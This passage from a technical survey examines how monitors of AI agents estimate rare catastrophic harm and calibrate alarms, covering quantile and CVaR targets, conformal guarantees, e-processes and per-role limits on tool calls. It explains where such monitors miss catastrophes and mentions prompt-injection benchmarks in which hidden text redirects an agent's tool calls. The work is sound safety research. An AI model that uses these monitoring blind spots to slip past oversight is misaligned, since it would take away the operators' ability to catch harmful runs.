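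*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presents QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the outcomes. Each of its N outputs represents 1/N of the distribution. The pinball loss trains output i to be the quantile at the middle of its share, at level (2i − 1)/(2N). Each label is the immediate reward plus one of the outputs for the next state, and the algorithm compares every current output with every label. The mean is the average of all the outputs, and CVaR is the average of the highest ones. Unlike C51, QR-DQN doesn't require the range of outcomes to be set in advance.

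Both algorithms beat earlier agents on Atari games, but they still chose actions by the mean of the learned distribution, so their scores don't show that the tails were accurate.

### Events that disappear from the readout

With 32 outputs, the highest quantile in QR-DQN is at level 63/64, or 98.4%. If fewer than about 1.6% of completions end in catastrophe, a perfectly trained monitor sets all 32 outputs to harmless values. For B, every output is 0, so the mean and every CVaR computed from them are also 0. A monitor trained with ordinary squared error would still give B a score of 1.

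For slightly more common events, the computed mean is too high instead of too low. A 2% risk of harm 100 raises the top output to 100, and because that output represents 3.1% of the distribution, the computed mean is 3.1 instead of 2.

These errors can grow when a monitor learns from its own later predictions. Suppose that 60% of runs from an earlier prefix reach the prefix with the 2% risk, and the rest are safe. The true risk at the earlier prefix is 1.2%, which is too small to raise the top output, so it should disappear from the monitor's predictions. But the monitor treats the later risk as 3.1%, and 60% of that is 1.9%, which is enough to raise the top output. The earlier prefix therefore also gets an apparent risk of 3.1%.

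Dabney and colleagues note that more quantiles help distinguish low-probability events. Their Atari agent used 200 quantiles, the highest at 99.75%, which is enough for B but not for a risk of one in 1,000. A risk of one in 10,000 would need more than 5,000 evenly spaced quantiles. A developer could place more quantiles near 100%, but would still need enough examples of catastrophe to train them.

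C51 has no such limit on probability, because it can give its top level a probability of one in a million, but it does limit severity. It treats every outcome beyond its range as equal to the top level, so with a range of 0 to 100, a harm of 10,000 counts as 100. Extending the range to 10,000 puts the levels 200 apart. C51 then represents prefix A, where harm is always 2, as a 99% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of 200. The mean is still 2, but the CVaR for the worst 5% rises to 40, above prefix B's.

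| Form of the distribution | A: CVaR, worst 5% | B: mean | B: CVaR, worst 5% | B: CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 51 levels, 0 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 51 levels, 0 to 10,000 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 32 quantiles | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 quantiles | 2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |

Unevenly spaced levels, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on up to 10,000, would reduce this problem. For rare catastrophes of roughly known size, fixed harm levels seem the safer choice.

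A common smoothing of the pinball loss can also change what the outputs represent. Dabney and colleagues got their best results with a version that uses squared error for errors below a set size, which was 1 in their experiments. If harm scores run from 0 to 1, no error exceeds that size, and the outputs become expectiles. If harm is 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, the highest of 32 outputs would be about 0.39, while the 98.4% quantile is 0. The outputs still reflect the rare harm, but their average is no longer the mean harm score.

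### How quantile errors affect CVaR

An implicit quantile network avoids a fixed grid by taking the quantile level as an input. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use one to predict the safety costs of simulated robots and vehicles, and prove a limit on the resulting CVaR error. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. For the worst share α,

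|estimated CVaR − true CVaR| ≤ δ / √α.

CVaR uses only the quantiles in the worst share α, and all of the error might be there. In that case the mean squared error within the share is δ²/α, and its square root is δ/√α. For the worst 1%, √α is 0.1, so the CVaR error can be ten times δ.

The CVaR error can equal the bound, as prefix B shows. A monitor that predicts 0 at every level is wrong by 100 on 1% of the levels, so δ is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The bound for the worst 1% is 10/0.1 = 100, which is also the error in the monitor's CVaR. A monitor can have a root-mean-square error of only 10 on a scale of 100 and still miss the catastrophe entirely.

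Keswani and colleagues prove that an operator could allow for the error and restore the guarantee by lowering the alarm threshold by δ/√α. They don't do this in their experiments because computing δ requires the true distribution. They argue that the error is small because the training loss quickly falls to a low value, but this is weak evidence when events are rare. On prefix B, the pinball loss averaged over all levels is 0.500 for a monitor that always predicts 0 and 0.495 for a perfect one. They mostly avoid the problem in their experiments by using the worst 50% of outcomes, for which the bound is only 1.4 times δ.

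### Language models judged at the end

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to learn the distribution when a language model gets a reward only at the end of its output. They sample completions from a prefix, sort the final rewards into bins, and train a model to predict the bin. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the bin that occurred. They don't use the distributional Bellman equation, so the labels stay fixed during training and rounding errors can't build up from step to step.

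The same method would work for a monitor, with harm scores in place of rewards. It also suits agents whose tools respond unpredictably, since the label is the final outcome. A developer loses little by not using temporal-difference learning, because text prefixes rarely repeat.

Zhou and colleagues use the predictions to steer a second language model toward better answers. To do this, they compute η log E[exp(Z/η)], which is the entropic risk with λ = 1/η, applied to reward. The learned distribution doesn't depend on η, so they can change η without retraining the network. An operator could likewise compare entropic risk at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 with one trained monitor.

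With yes/no labels, the distribution is a single probability, and in that case Zhou and colleagues use a network with one output and binary cross-entropy. *Start Classifying* (2026) still reports a benefit from predicting 101 bins. It studies critics, models that predict the final reward of a partial answer while a language model is in training. Its method spreads each label over neighboring bins and uses only the mean of the predicted distribution. On the same reasoning prefixes, this critic had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than one trained with squared error.

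The language models trained with the 101-bin critic also did better on mathematics problems, averaging 18.7% accuracy against 15.9%. Accuracy was 15.5% with a critic that predicted only success or failure, so switching to a classification loss doesn't explain the gain. Extra bins can make a mean easier to learn, but they add no information about severity beyond what the labels contain.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses the tails directly, but its purpose is to help language models learn well from noisy rewards. It trains a critic to predict quantiles of the reward at every token. The critic is penalized when its predicted low-reward tail is more spread out than the labels, and when its predicted mean reward is too low, but not for the opposite errors. If low reward means harm, both penalties push the critic toward underestimating danger, although a further term fits the average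 of the worst outcomes. This may be sensible when most extreme labels are mistakes, but a monitor has to detect the ones that are real.

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, replaces separate quantiles with a network that turns random noise into samples from the predicted distribution. Both papers measure how well the trained language models perform, so neither shows how well the critics predict rare bad endings.

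### Scores that change over time

The mean for a prefix always equals the average of the means that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. In the deletion request example, B's mean rises to 50 in 2% of runs and falls to 0 in the rest, so B's mean before the split is 1. Tail scores don't combine this way. The CVaR for the worst 5% is 100 after the request and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2, but B's CVaR is 20. The 95% quantile also averages to 2, but B's is 0. A monitor trained to predict the average of its own later CVaRs would therefore produce a tenth of the correct score for B.

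A monitor that predicts the whole distribution avoids this error, because distributions mix correctly. But decisions based on the CVaR of that distribution can still conflict over time. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this problem, called time inconsistency, for an agent that makes plans. The action the agent plans for a future state may no longer look best by the same risk measure once it gets there. A monitor has the equivalent problem when it ranks two runs in an order that is certain to reverse or become a tie, as in the earlier example with the 8% chances of reaching A and B.

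One remedy is a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR again at every step. For B, the worst 5% of next prefixes are the 2% that score 100 and another 3% that score 0, so the nested measure is 40, twice B's ordinary CVaR. According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), nested measures are consistent over time and can be calculated step by step, but are usually hard to interpret. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that they can be much more conservative.

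The difference between ordinary and nested CVaR grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a catastrophe of harm 100 requires three unlikely steps in a row, each with a 5% chance. Its probability is one in 8,000, and the ordinary CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.25. The nested CVaR is 100, because at each step the worst 5% contains only runs that move closer to the catastrophe. A monitor that applied CVaR at every token of a long response could flag almost anything.

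A developer can also introduce nesting by accident. QR-DQN compares each output with all the quantiles of the next state, which reproduces the mixture. The formula in *DVPO* compares only quantiles at the same level, so it pushes the critic toward a quantile of later quantiles when the labels come partly from later predictions.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a paper on two-stage decisions, describes another remedy, which adjusts the worst share as the run proceeds. The worst 5% of B's completions includes all of the 2% that follow a deletion request, so after a request the monitor should average harm over all completions, which gives 50. The other 3% comes from the remaining runs, where harm is 0. The weighted average is (2 × 50 + 3 × 0)/5 = 20, B's correct CVaR. This adjustment is harder to use for choosing actions. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*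 (2025) examines failures of a planning method based on such adjustments and concludes that using it to train one policy for all risk levels is structurally flawed.

Many planning algorithms instead add a running total to the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this idea to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011. It relies on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR depends on the average amount by which harm exceeds a level q. For a fixed q, this average is an ordinary expected value, and an agent only has to track how much of the allowance q remains. If q is 30 and the agent has already done 20 units of harm, 10 units remain, so another 15 would produce an excess of 5. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the corresponding update for rewards, which subtracts each step's reward from the remaining amount. *Beyond CVaR*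 (2025) extends the approach to risk measures that average several CVaRs with different weights.

This suggests a practical tail target for monitors. The operator chooses q once, before the run starts, and the monitor predicts the expected harm above q. With q = 50, A and C score 0 and B scores 0.5. Because the target is still an expected value, later scores average to the earlier one, and Ville's inequality limits how often the score can reach an alarm threshold. A text prefix already records earlier harm, so the monitor may not need the running total as a separate input.

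Ordinary CVaR has a weaker form of the same guarantee. The average of later CVaRs can be lower than the current CVaR, as in the example, where the average is 2 and the current CVaR is 20, but it can never be higher. Ville's inequality therefore still holds, so at most 20% of runs from B can reach a CVaR of 100, and in the example only 2% do.

### Total harm and the worst moment

The distributional Bellman equation adds up harm over a run. An agent that annoys 50 customers, with harm 2 each time, has the same total as one that deletes a database with harm 100. If the operator cares about the most harmful single event, the monitor should predict the maximum instead. A small change to the equation gives

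M(h_t) =ᴰ max(c_t, M(h_{t+1})),

where M is the worst harm at any step from t onward. The first agent then scores 2 and the second 100.

The sum suits harms that accumulate, such as wasted money or staff time, while the maximum suits harms such as a leaked password or a destroyed backup, where many small mistakes don't add up to one disaster. When a judge scores only the finished run, the two targets are the same, and the judge's instructions determine whether small harms add up.

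To predict the maximum harm from step to step, a monitor needs more than the mean of the later harm. Suppose the current step does harm 10, and the rest of the run has a 1% chance of harm 100 and is otherwise harmless. The worst harm is 100 in 1% of runs and 10 in the others, with a mean of 10.9. A monitor that kept only the mean of the later harm, which is 1, would calculate max(10, 1) = 10 and miss the 1% chance of harm 100. A monitor that kept the whole distribution could account for it by raising every outcome below 10 to 10. A developer with finished runs can avoid this calculation by labeling each prefix with the largest harm that occurs from that point on.

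### Optimal transport for partial reasoning

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) extends the work of Park and colleagues on partial solutions to math problems, so its quantiles describe uncertainty about the probability of success rather than about the outcome itself. Park and colleagues trained three separate quantiles. The new method predicts the quantile at any level and guarantees that a higher level never gets a lower value.

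The method uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one probability distribution onto another. When the distributions lie on a line, the most efficient map preserves the order of the points, so it can serve as a quantile function. The researchers built this ordering into a pair of neural networks that read the internal states of a process reward model. For comparison, they trained quantile regression at 11 quantile levels.

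They tested six language models on the same two problem sets as Park and colleagues, MATH500 and the harder AIME. With the main reward model, optimal transport reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, while quantile regression reduced it by 25% and 47%. The comparison somewhat favors optimal transport, because the researchers used the mean of its distribution but the median of quantile regression's, and the mean minimizes expected squared error, which the Brier score measures. The MATH500 results also include problems from the training set. But the average pinball loss, which doesn't depend on the choice of mean or median, was more than a third lower with optimal transport on both problem sets.

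The results depend heavily on the underlying reward model. With the Math-Shepherd reward model, both methods produced worse Brier scores on AIME than no correction, by an average of 52% for optimal transport and 62% for quantile regression. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover useful estimates from a reward model with unreliable signals.

A full distribution can be more useful than any single quantile when an operator has to decide how much effort to put in. In the earlier example with failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the operator would make 13 attempts based on the mean and 44 based on the 90% quantile. Ma and colleagues average the chance of at least one success over the whole distribution, and by that rule 38 attempts are enough for an average success rate of 99%. This rule also uses an expected value, but it is the expected success rate, which is the quantity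 the operator wants to control.

The two methods differed most at extreme quantiles. When the researchers used different quantiles of the success probability to set the number of attempts, accuracy on AIME fell sharply above the 80% level with quantile regression, but more gradually with optimal transport. The researchers attribute the sharp drop to poor calibration in the tail. If training included the 100% level, as the evaluation did, that may explain part of the drop, because the pinball loss doesn't penalize overestimates at that level.

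A cautious monitor, however, would use low quantiles of success, because high quantiles are the optimistic end. The average pinball loss covers only levels from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, so it doesn't show how accurate a 99% quantile of the failure probability would be. Ma and colleagues also warn that noise from a limited number of rollouts can harm calibration in the tails.

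## What do conformal bounds guarantee about missed catastrophes?

Conformal methods use held-out runs to give an already trained monitor a bound or an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds regardless of the monitor's quality or training target. But it usually applies to the error rate averaged over all runs, and a rare catastrophe has almost no effect on that average.

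### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. A developer sets aside n finished runs that played no part in training and takes one prefix from each, such as the first ten steps. For an upper bound on harm, the error of each prediction is the actual harm minus the predicted harm. The developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank

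k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The upper bound for a new run is its predicted harm plus this error.

With 19 held-out runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12, a prefix with a predicted harm of 3 gets an upper bound of 15. The new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, and the bound holds if it is one of the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. For a 99% bound, the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 held-out errors, so no finite bound is possible. A finite 99% bound needs at least 99 held-out runs.

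This argument does not require accurate predictions. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores yield a valid guarantee, though the resulting bounds are useless. The method can also correct a monitor's predicted quantiles. It adds the same chosen error to each one, so the prefixes stay in the same order. Prefix B has a 95% quantile of 0 despite its 1% chance of catastrophe, so after the correction it still has the same bound as a prefix that never leads to harm.

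### What the guarantee averages over

A 99% conformal bound has to hold for 99% of all runs, which may not include any of the catastrophic ones. Suppose 0.5% of runs end with harm 100, the rest end with harm 0, and a monitor predicts 0 for every run. A typical set of 999 held-out runs contains about five catastrophes. The conformal method uses the 990th smallest error, which is 0, so every new run gets an upper bound of 0. This bound is correct for 99.5% of runs, more than the required 99%, but wrong for every catastrophe.

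Medical researchers have found milder versions of this problem in real data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that a skin lesion classifier met its overall guarantee by covering ordinary moles more often than required and every other class, including melanoma, less often. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that a guarantee for predictions of Alzheimer's disease held on average but failed for high-risk patients.

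Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for each individual prefix, which would solve the problem, is impossible in general without assumptions about the data. A long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the held-out runs contain no direct evidence about how often that exact prefix ends badly. To be right for every prefix under any distribution, a method would have to assign the maximum possible harm to nearly all of them.

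The usual guarantee also averages over the choice of held-out runs. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give poor coverage. In the example with 19 runs, about 8% of possible sets give a bound that holds for less than 80% of future runs. A developer who calibrates once can't tell whether their set is one of these. Stricter methods limit the probability of an unlucky set, usually to 5% or 10%, but they need more data or a more cautious threshold.

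### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the method from bounds to other kinds of error, as long as moving a threshold in one direction can never increase the error. Missed catastrophes meet this condition, because lowering an alarm threshold can only reduce them. To keep the share of runs that end in a missed catastrophe at or below α, a developer picks the highest threshold for which

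(missed catastrophes in the held-out runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new run is also a miss.

With a target of α = 1% and five catastrophes in 999 held-out runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses all five and scores (5 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.6%. This meets the target, so the procedure sets the threshold too high for any run to reach.

The guarantee is still useful to an operator who sets α to the rate of missed catastrophes they can tolerate, such as one per 10,000 runs. If a developer applies a fixed threshold to 29,956 held-out runs and finds no missed catastrophe, the true rate of misses is below that limit with 95% confidence. The held-out runs don't have to contain any catastrophes. But an agent that causes one catastrophe in 100,000 runs would meet the limit even without a monitor, so the result is evidence that the whole system is safe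 enough but doesn't show that the monitor works.

### Calibration on harmful runs alone

A developer who wants to guarantee a catch rate (the share of catastrophic runs that the monitor flags) has to calibrate on catastrophic runs alone. Schirmer and colleagues do this by applying the formula above only to harmful runs. If the threshold is low enough to catch all 20 of 20 held-out catastrophes, the miss rate is at most 1/21, or 4.8%, on average over possible sets of 20.

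The same data support only a lower catch rate with high confidence. A monitor with a true catch rate of c catches all 20 with probability c²⁰, which is 5% when c is about 86%. Catching 20 out of 20 therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the true catch rate is at least about 86%. If the monitor misses one of the 20, this lower bound falls to about 78%.

| Held-out catastrophes, all caught | Guaranteed catch rate on average | Catch rate supported with 95% confidence |
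|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.2% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.97% | 99.9% |

If one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, collecting 299 catastrophes takes about 3 million runs, so developers would need another source of examples.

A high catch rate can also cause many false alarms, because the threshold has to be as low as the lowest score among the catastrophes. Suppose 19 catastrophes score above 0.5 and one scores 0.02. If 30% of harmless runs reach 0.02 at some point, catching all 20 means a false-alarm rate of 30%.

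The training target affects how many false alarms a monitor raises. If the catastrophes all come from prefix B, a monitor trained to predict the mean can catch them only by also flagging A and C, while one trained to predict CVaR for the worst 1% can flag B alone. Calibration gives both monitors the same guarantee, but the first raises many more false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues tested miss-rate control on mathematics problems, treating wrong solutions as the harm. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%. The researchers knew of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate.

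### Monitors that limit false alarms

Most current guarantees, including the conformal version of value-filtered decoding, limit the false-alarm rate rather than the miss rate. Developers can calibrate such a limit on harmless runs, which are plentiful. But the limit allows any number of misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example. It tests monitors that read an agent's internal activations, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that the agent's tools return. One monitor ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. Gao had decided in advance that a proper test needed 40 such cases, so the exact catch rate is uncertain,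 but the result shows that good ranking and a false-alarm limit together don't guarantee that a monitor will catch attacks.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms for a different purpose, to save computation by stopping agents that are going to fail their task. After each of the first six rounds, a linear classifier predicts the risk of failure from the agent's internal activations, and the system stops the run if that risk is above the round's threshold. The paper defines "recall" as the share of successful runs that pass all six checks, so a recall of 90% is a false-alarm rate of 10%. This recall does not measure how many failures the system catches.

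Each check has its own budget, the minimum share of successful runs it must let through. Six possible budgets for each of six checks give 46,656 combinations. The researchers set thresholds for each combination on one group of tasks. They then used a second group to choose the combination that saved the most computation, considering only those whose recall on that group was at least two percentage points above the target.

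They tested this system on three small language models, each with 800 runs in a crafting game and 800 in a simulated online shop. At 90% recall, it saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens in the game and 54.9% in the shop. At 95% recall, it saved up to 45.0% and 41.5%. At the 90% target, the six checks together saved between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the best single check, partly because failures became predictable at different times. For two of the models, the classifier could predict failure in the game after one round, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81. For one model in the shop, it was close to chance until the third round.

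Average recall was always within 2.4 percentage points of its target, but individual results varied more. In a separate test without the two-point margin, recall fell below the target in up to 12 of 20 random splits of the data. With the margin, this happened in at most four.

To get a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues fix the whole system and then test it once on new runs. The calculation is the same as for catastrophes, but uses successful runs instead. If n successful runs all survive, the highest recall they can guarantee with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). With 114 runs, this is about 97.4%. Guaranteeing 99% takes 299 successful runs, which are far easier to collect than 299 catastrophic ones.

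If there are too few successful runs to support the target, the system stops no runs. Ruan and colleagues reasonably describe this as failing safely, because letting a run that will fail continue only wastes computation. In a catastrophe monitor, the same behavior would be dangerous because every harmful run would continue. Calibrating on harmful runs instead leads the monitor to flag every run when it has too little data. With fewer than 19 held-out catastrophes, that is the only way to guarantee an average miss rate of 5%.

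### From single steps to whole runs

A harmless run has to pass every check, so its chance of a false alarm can exceed the limit set for each check. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per check and independent checks, 40% of harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm in 10 checks, and 64% in 20. If the checks all flagged the same harmless runs, the rate would stay at 5%. Ruan and colleagues give an example with two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. The rates for each check can't show which case applies.

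*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about predicted probabilities. A monitor can be calibrated at every step and still be wrong about the whole run. For example, if each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time, the probability that at least one goes wrong can be anything from 10% to 20%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the steps. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, notes that three steps with a total limit of 10% would get about 3.3% each. This division is valid however the errors are related, but it is stricter than necessary when the same runs cause errors at several steps. In Li's tests on a two-step system for detecting network intrusions, 92.7% of cases were covered at both steps, against a target of 90%.

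A better method is to calibrate a monitor on the highest score in each run. A run sets off the alarm if and only if its highest score reaches the threshold, so calibration doesn't need to account for the number of steps or the connections between them. Schirmer and colleagues use this method for their single-threshold monitors. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chains of reasoning. The system keeps the longest opening in which every step scores below a threshold, and it counts one failure if that opening contains any error. The guarantee is again an average over all chains, so if only 4% of chains contained an error, the system could keep every chain whole and still meet a 5% limit on failures.

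Extra checks reduce misses, because a harmful run needs to set off only one alarm. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs at step 5, it catches at least 95% over the whole run. However, a catastrophic run's highest score may come after the damage. A developer who wants a guarantee of timely alarms should calibrate on each held-out catastrophe's highest score before the harmful action, or before an earlier cutoff if reviewers need time to respond. Schirmer and colleagues count an alarm at any step as a catch, so their guarantee does not cover lead time.

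### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use one to detect agent runs that will fail. Restated for harm, their measure after step t is

M_t = probability of the scores so far among harmful runs / probability of the same scores among harmless runs.

This is the ratio behind the bound for value-filtered decoding, with a monitor's scores in place of the text. It starts at 1. If each score, given the earlier ones, is twice as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, the ratio reaches 16 after four steps and 32 after five. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of harmless runs. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of harmless runs, however long the runs are and without further calibration.

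An alarm at that threshold can still be a weak warning. If a run's starting risk is one in 1,000, an e-process value of 20 raises it to only about 2%. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that no other e-process has a logarithm that grows faster on average in harmful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate M_t, using a separate logistic regression for each step, and errors in the estimate can break the 5% limit. They therefore also offer a version that sets the threshold from the highest values of M_t in held-out successful runs. This calibration would work with any score, so the guarantee no longer depends on the e-process. The e-process now serves to provide a score that rises quickly in failing runs.

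Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with a single threshold on the original score. On the mathematics problems, the version with the 1/α threshold caught the most wrong solutions at strict false-alarm limits, but for the Mistral model it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits. The recalibrated version stayed within its limits and caught about as many wrong solutions as a single threshold with a guarantee of the same kind.

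The single thresholds raised the alarm earlier, on average about halfway through the solution. This average includes only the wrong solutions that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also caught some hard cases late would look slower. The recalibrated e-process caught the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the single thresholds caught the most on a dataset with a verifier trained to detect harm token by token. The simpler method therefore seems a reasonable default, and the quality of the original score matters more than the choice of method.

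Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit misses instead of false alarms. The test would then treat every run as harmful until there was enough evidence to clear it, and would clear at most 5% of the harmful ones. This would suit a system that delays an irreversible action until the run has been cleared. But calibrating the test would require harmful runs, so the sample sizes in the table above would still apply.

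### Separate limits for critical groups

A developer can calibrate each group of cases separately so that common, harmless cases don't dominate a guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) applies this to the tool calls of AI agents. When an agent sends an email, for example, text from a web page may properly influence the body but should not determine the recipient. The researchers assign each field of a call a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and give each role its own threshold and its own limit on violations. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the system lets it through.

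A system can meet an overall limit on violations and still fail completely in the most important fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, a system calibrated to an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked target field. This can happen because an overall limit of α guarantees only a rate of at most α/p for a role that makes up a share p of all fields. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so even an overall limit of 1% would permit violations in up to about 8% of target fields.

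Separate calibration needs enough examples from every group. With n examples, the lowest limit a developer can guarantee on average is 1/(n + 1). The researchers had between 145 and 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 credential fields, too few for that limit, so they combined credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee covers only the combined group, so if credentials were 5% of it, a 1% limit would permit violations in 20% of credential fields. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* has the same difficulty with Alzheimer's patients. Its corrections work for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest.

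The added safety reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Averaged over six language models, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of cases without a defense, 6.0% with an overall limit and 0% with separate limits. But separate limits also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. When the system rejected every flagged call, the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9%. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values instead raised the share to 25.2%. The researchers estimated these figures from recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to try another approach after a rejection.

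A system can meet separate limits for each role and still miss rare attacks, because a role's violation rate counts both attacked and unattacked fields. In these benchmarks, 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked, so including the unattacked ones made little difference. If only 1% were attacked, a system could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which avoids this problem just as calibrating on catastrophic runs does.

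### The minimum share of runs to stop

Calibration can't make a monitor better at ranking runs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum share of outputs that any system must withhold to meet a risk limit. If the average risk is μ, the limit for the remaining outputs is α, and the worst possible loss is 1, that share is

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

In one of Kotte's examples, a language model that extracts names from text has an average error of 24%. To reduce this to 10%, a system must withhold at least 15.6% of the outputs. It can achieve this minimum only if it ranks the outputs perfectly and every output it withholds is completely wrong.

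For rare catastrophes, the minimum share of runs an operator has to stop is tiny. Reducing a risk of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 requires stopping at least nine runs in 10,000. A monitor whose scores carry no information could guarantee that reduction only by stopping every run, because any runs it let through would have the original risk. The main obstacle with rare harm is therefore how far the monitor's ranking is from perfect, which depends on its inputs, training data and target.

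### When deployed runs differ from calibration runs

All of these calibration methods assume that new runs resemble the held-out ones. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out runs together with the new one would not change their joint probability. The high-confidence guarantees require the stronger condition that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. If a developer updates the agent or attackers change their methods, neither condition holds.

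The resulting failures can be large. Li applied calibrated classifiers of network traffic to traffic from a different dataset. In all 12 combinations tested, the sets of plausible labels never contained the correct one, even where the classifier's best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all of the sets were empty, which gave an operator a visible warning. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a less obvious failure, in which coverage fell from 90% to 73.9% when language models saw other models agree unanimously on a wrong answer. In Gao's AgentDojo tests, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

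Rahman and colleagues use a standard result to bound the error rate after the distribution of cases changes. The new error rate is at most the original limit plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. Suppose a developer guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on staged catastrophes, but 20% of real catastrophes are of a kind that was not staged. If the monitor misses all of these, the true miss rate can reach 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%. The total variation distance is at most 20%, so the result gives a limit of 25%. An operator can't calculate this limit without knowing how common the new kind is.

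Adjusting the threshold as outcomes come in can help with slow changes in the data, but not always with sudden ones. Kotte tested one such method, adaptive conformal inference, on language models that extracted information and answered questions. When the data changed gradually, it reduced the violation rate from 60% to 4%. When Kotte moved a system to a different dataset where the average risk was above the limit, both the fixed threshold and the adaptive method exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A more cautious method avoided these violations by certifying none of the 16.

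Full recalibration restores the guarantee, but a weak monitor may then have to block many harmless actions. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's exact text did not appear in the material the agent read. A threshold set on ordinary attacks let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and up to 60% in the worst case. After recalibration on the new attacks, separate limits for each role kept the rate below 0.1%, but with the weakest detector this meant blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also requires labeled examples from the new conditions, and those examples must be catastrophes to restore a guaranteed catch rate for catastrophes.

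## Where do examples of catastrophe come from?

Developers need examples of catastrophe to train a monitor on a tail target and to calibrate its alarms, but ordinary runs produce very few. If one run in a million ends in catastrophe, collecting ten examples takes about ten million runs. At ten minutes per run, that is about 190 years of agent time, and the estimated probability of catastrophe would still have a relative standard error of about 32%. Developers can produce catastrophes in less agent time by changing the agent so that it fails more often, or by restarting runs from points where they have begun to go wrong. They can also estimate the probability of catastrophe by extrapolating from milder harms, but this produces no new examples.

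### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a modified agent that causes harm more often, then weights each run to correct for the modification. If run x has probability p(x) under the original agent and q(x) under the modified one, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated probability of catastrophe is the sum of the weights of the catastrophic runs divided by the total number of runs.

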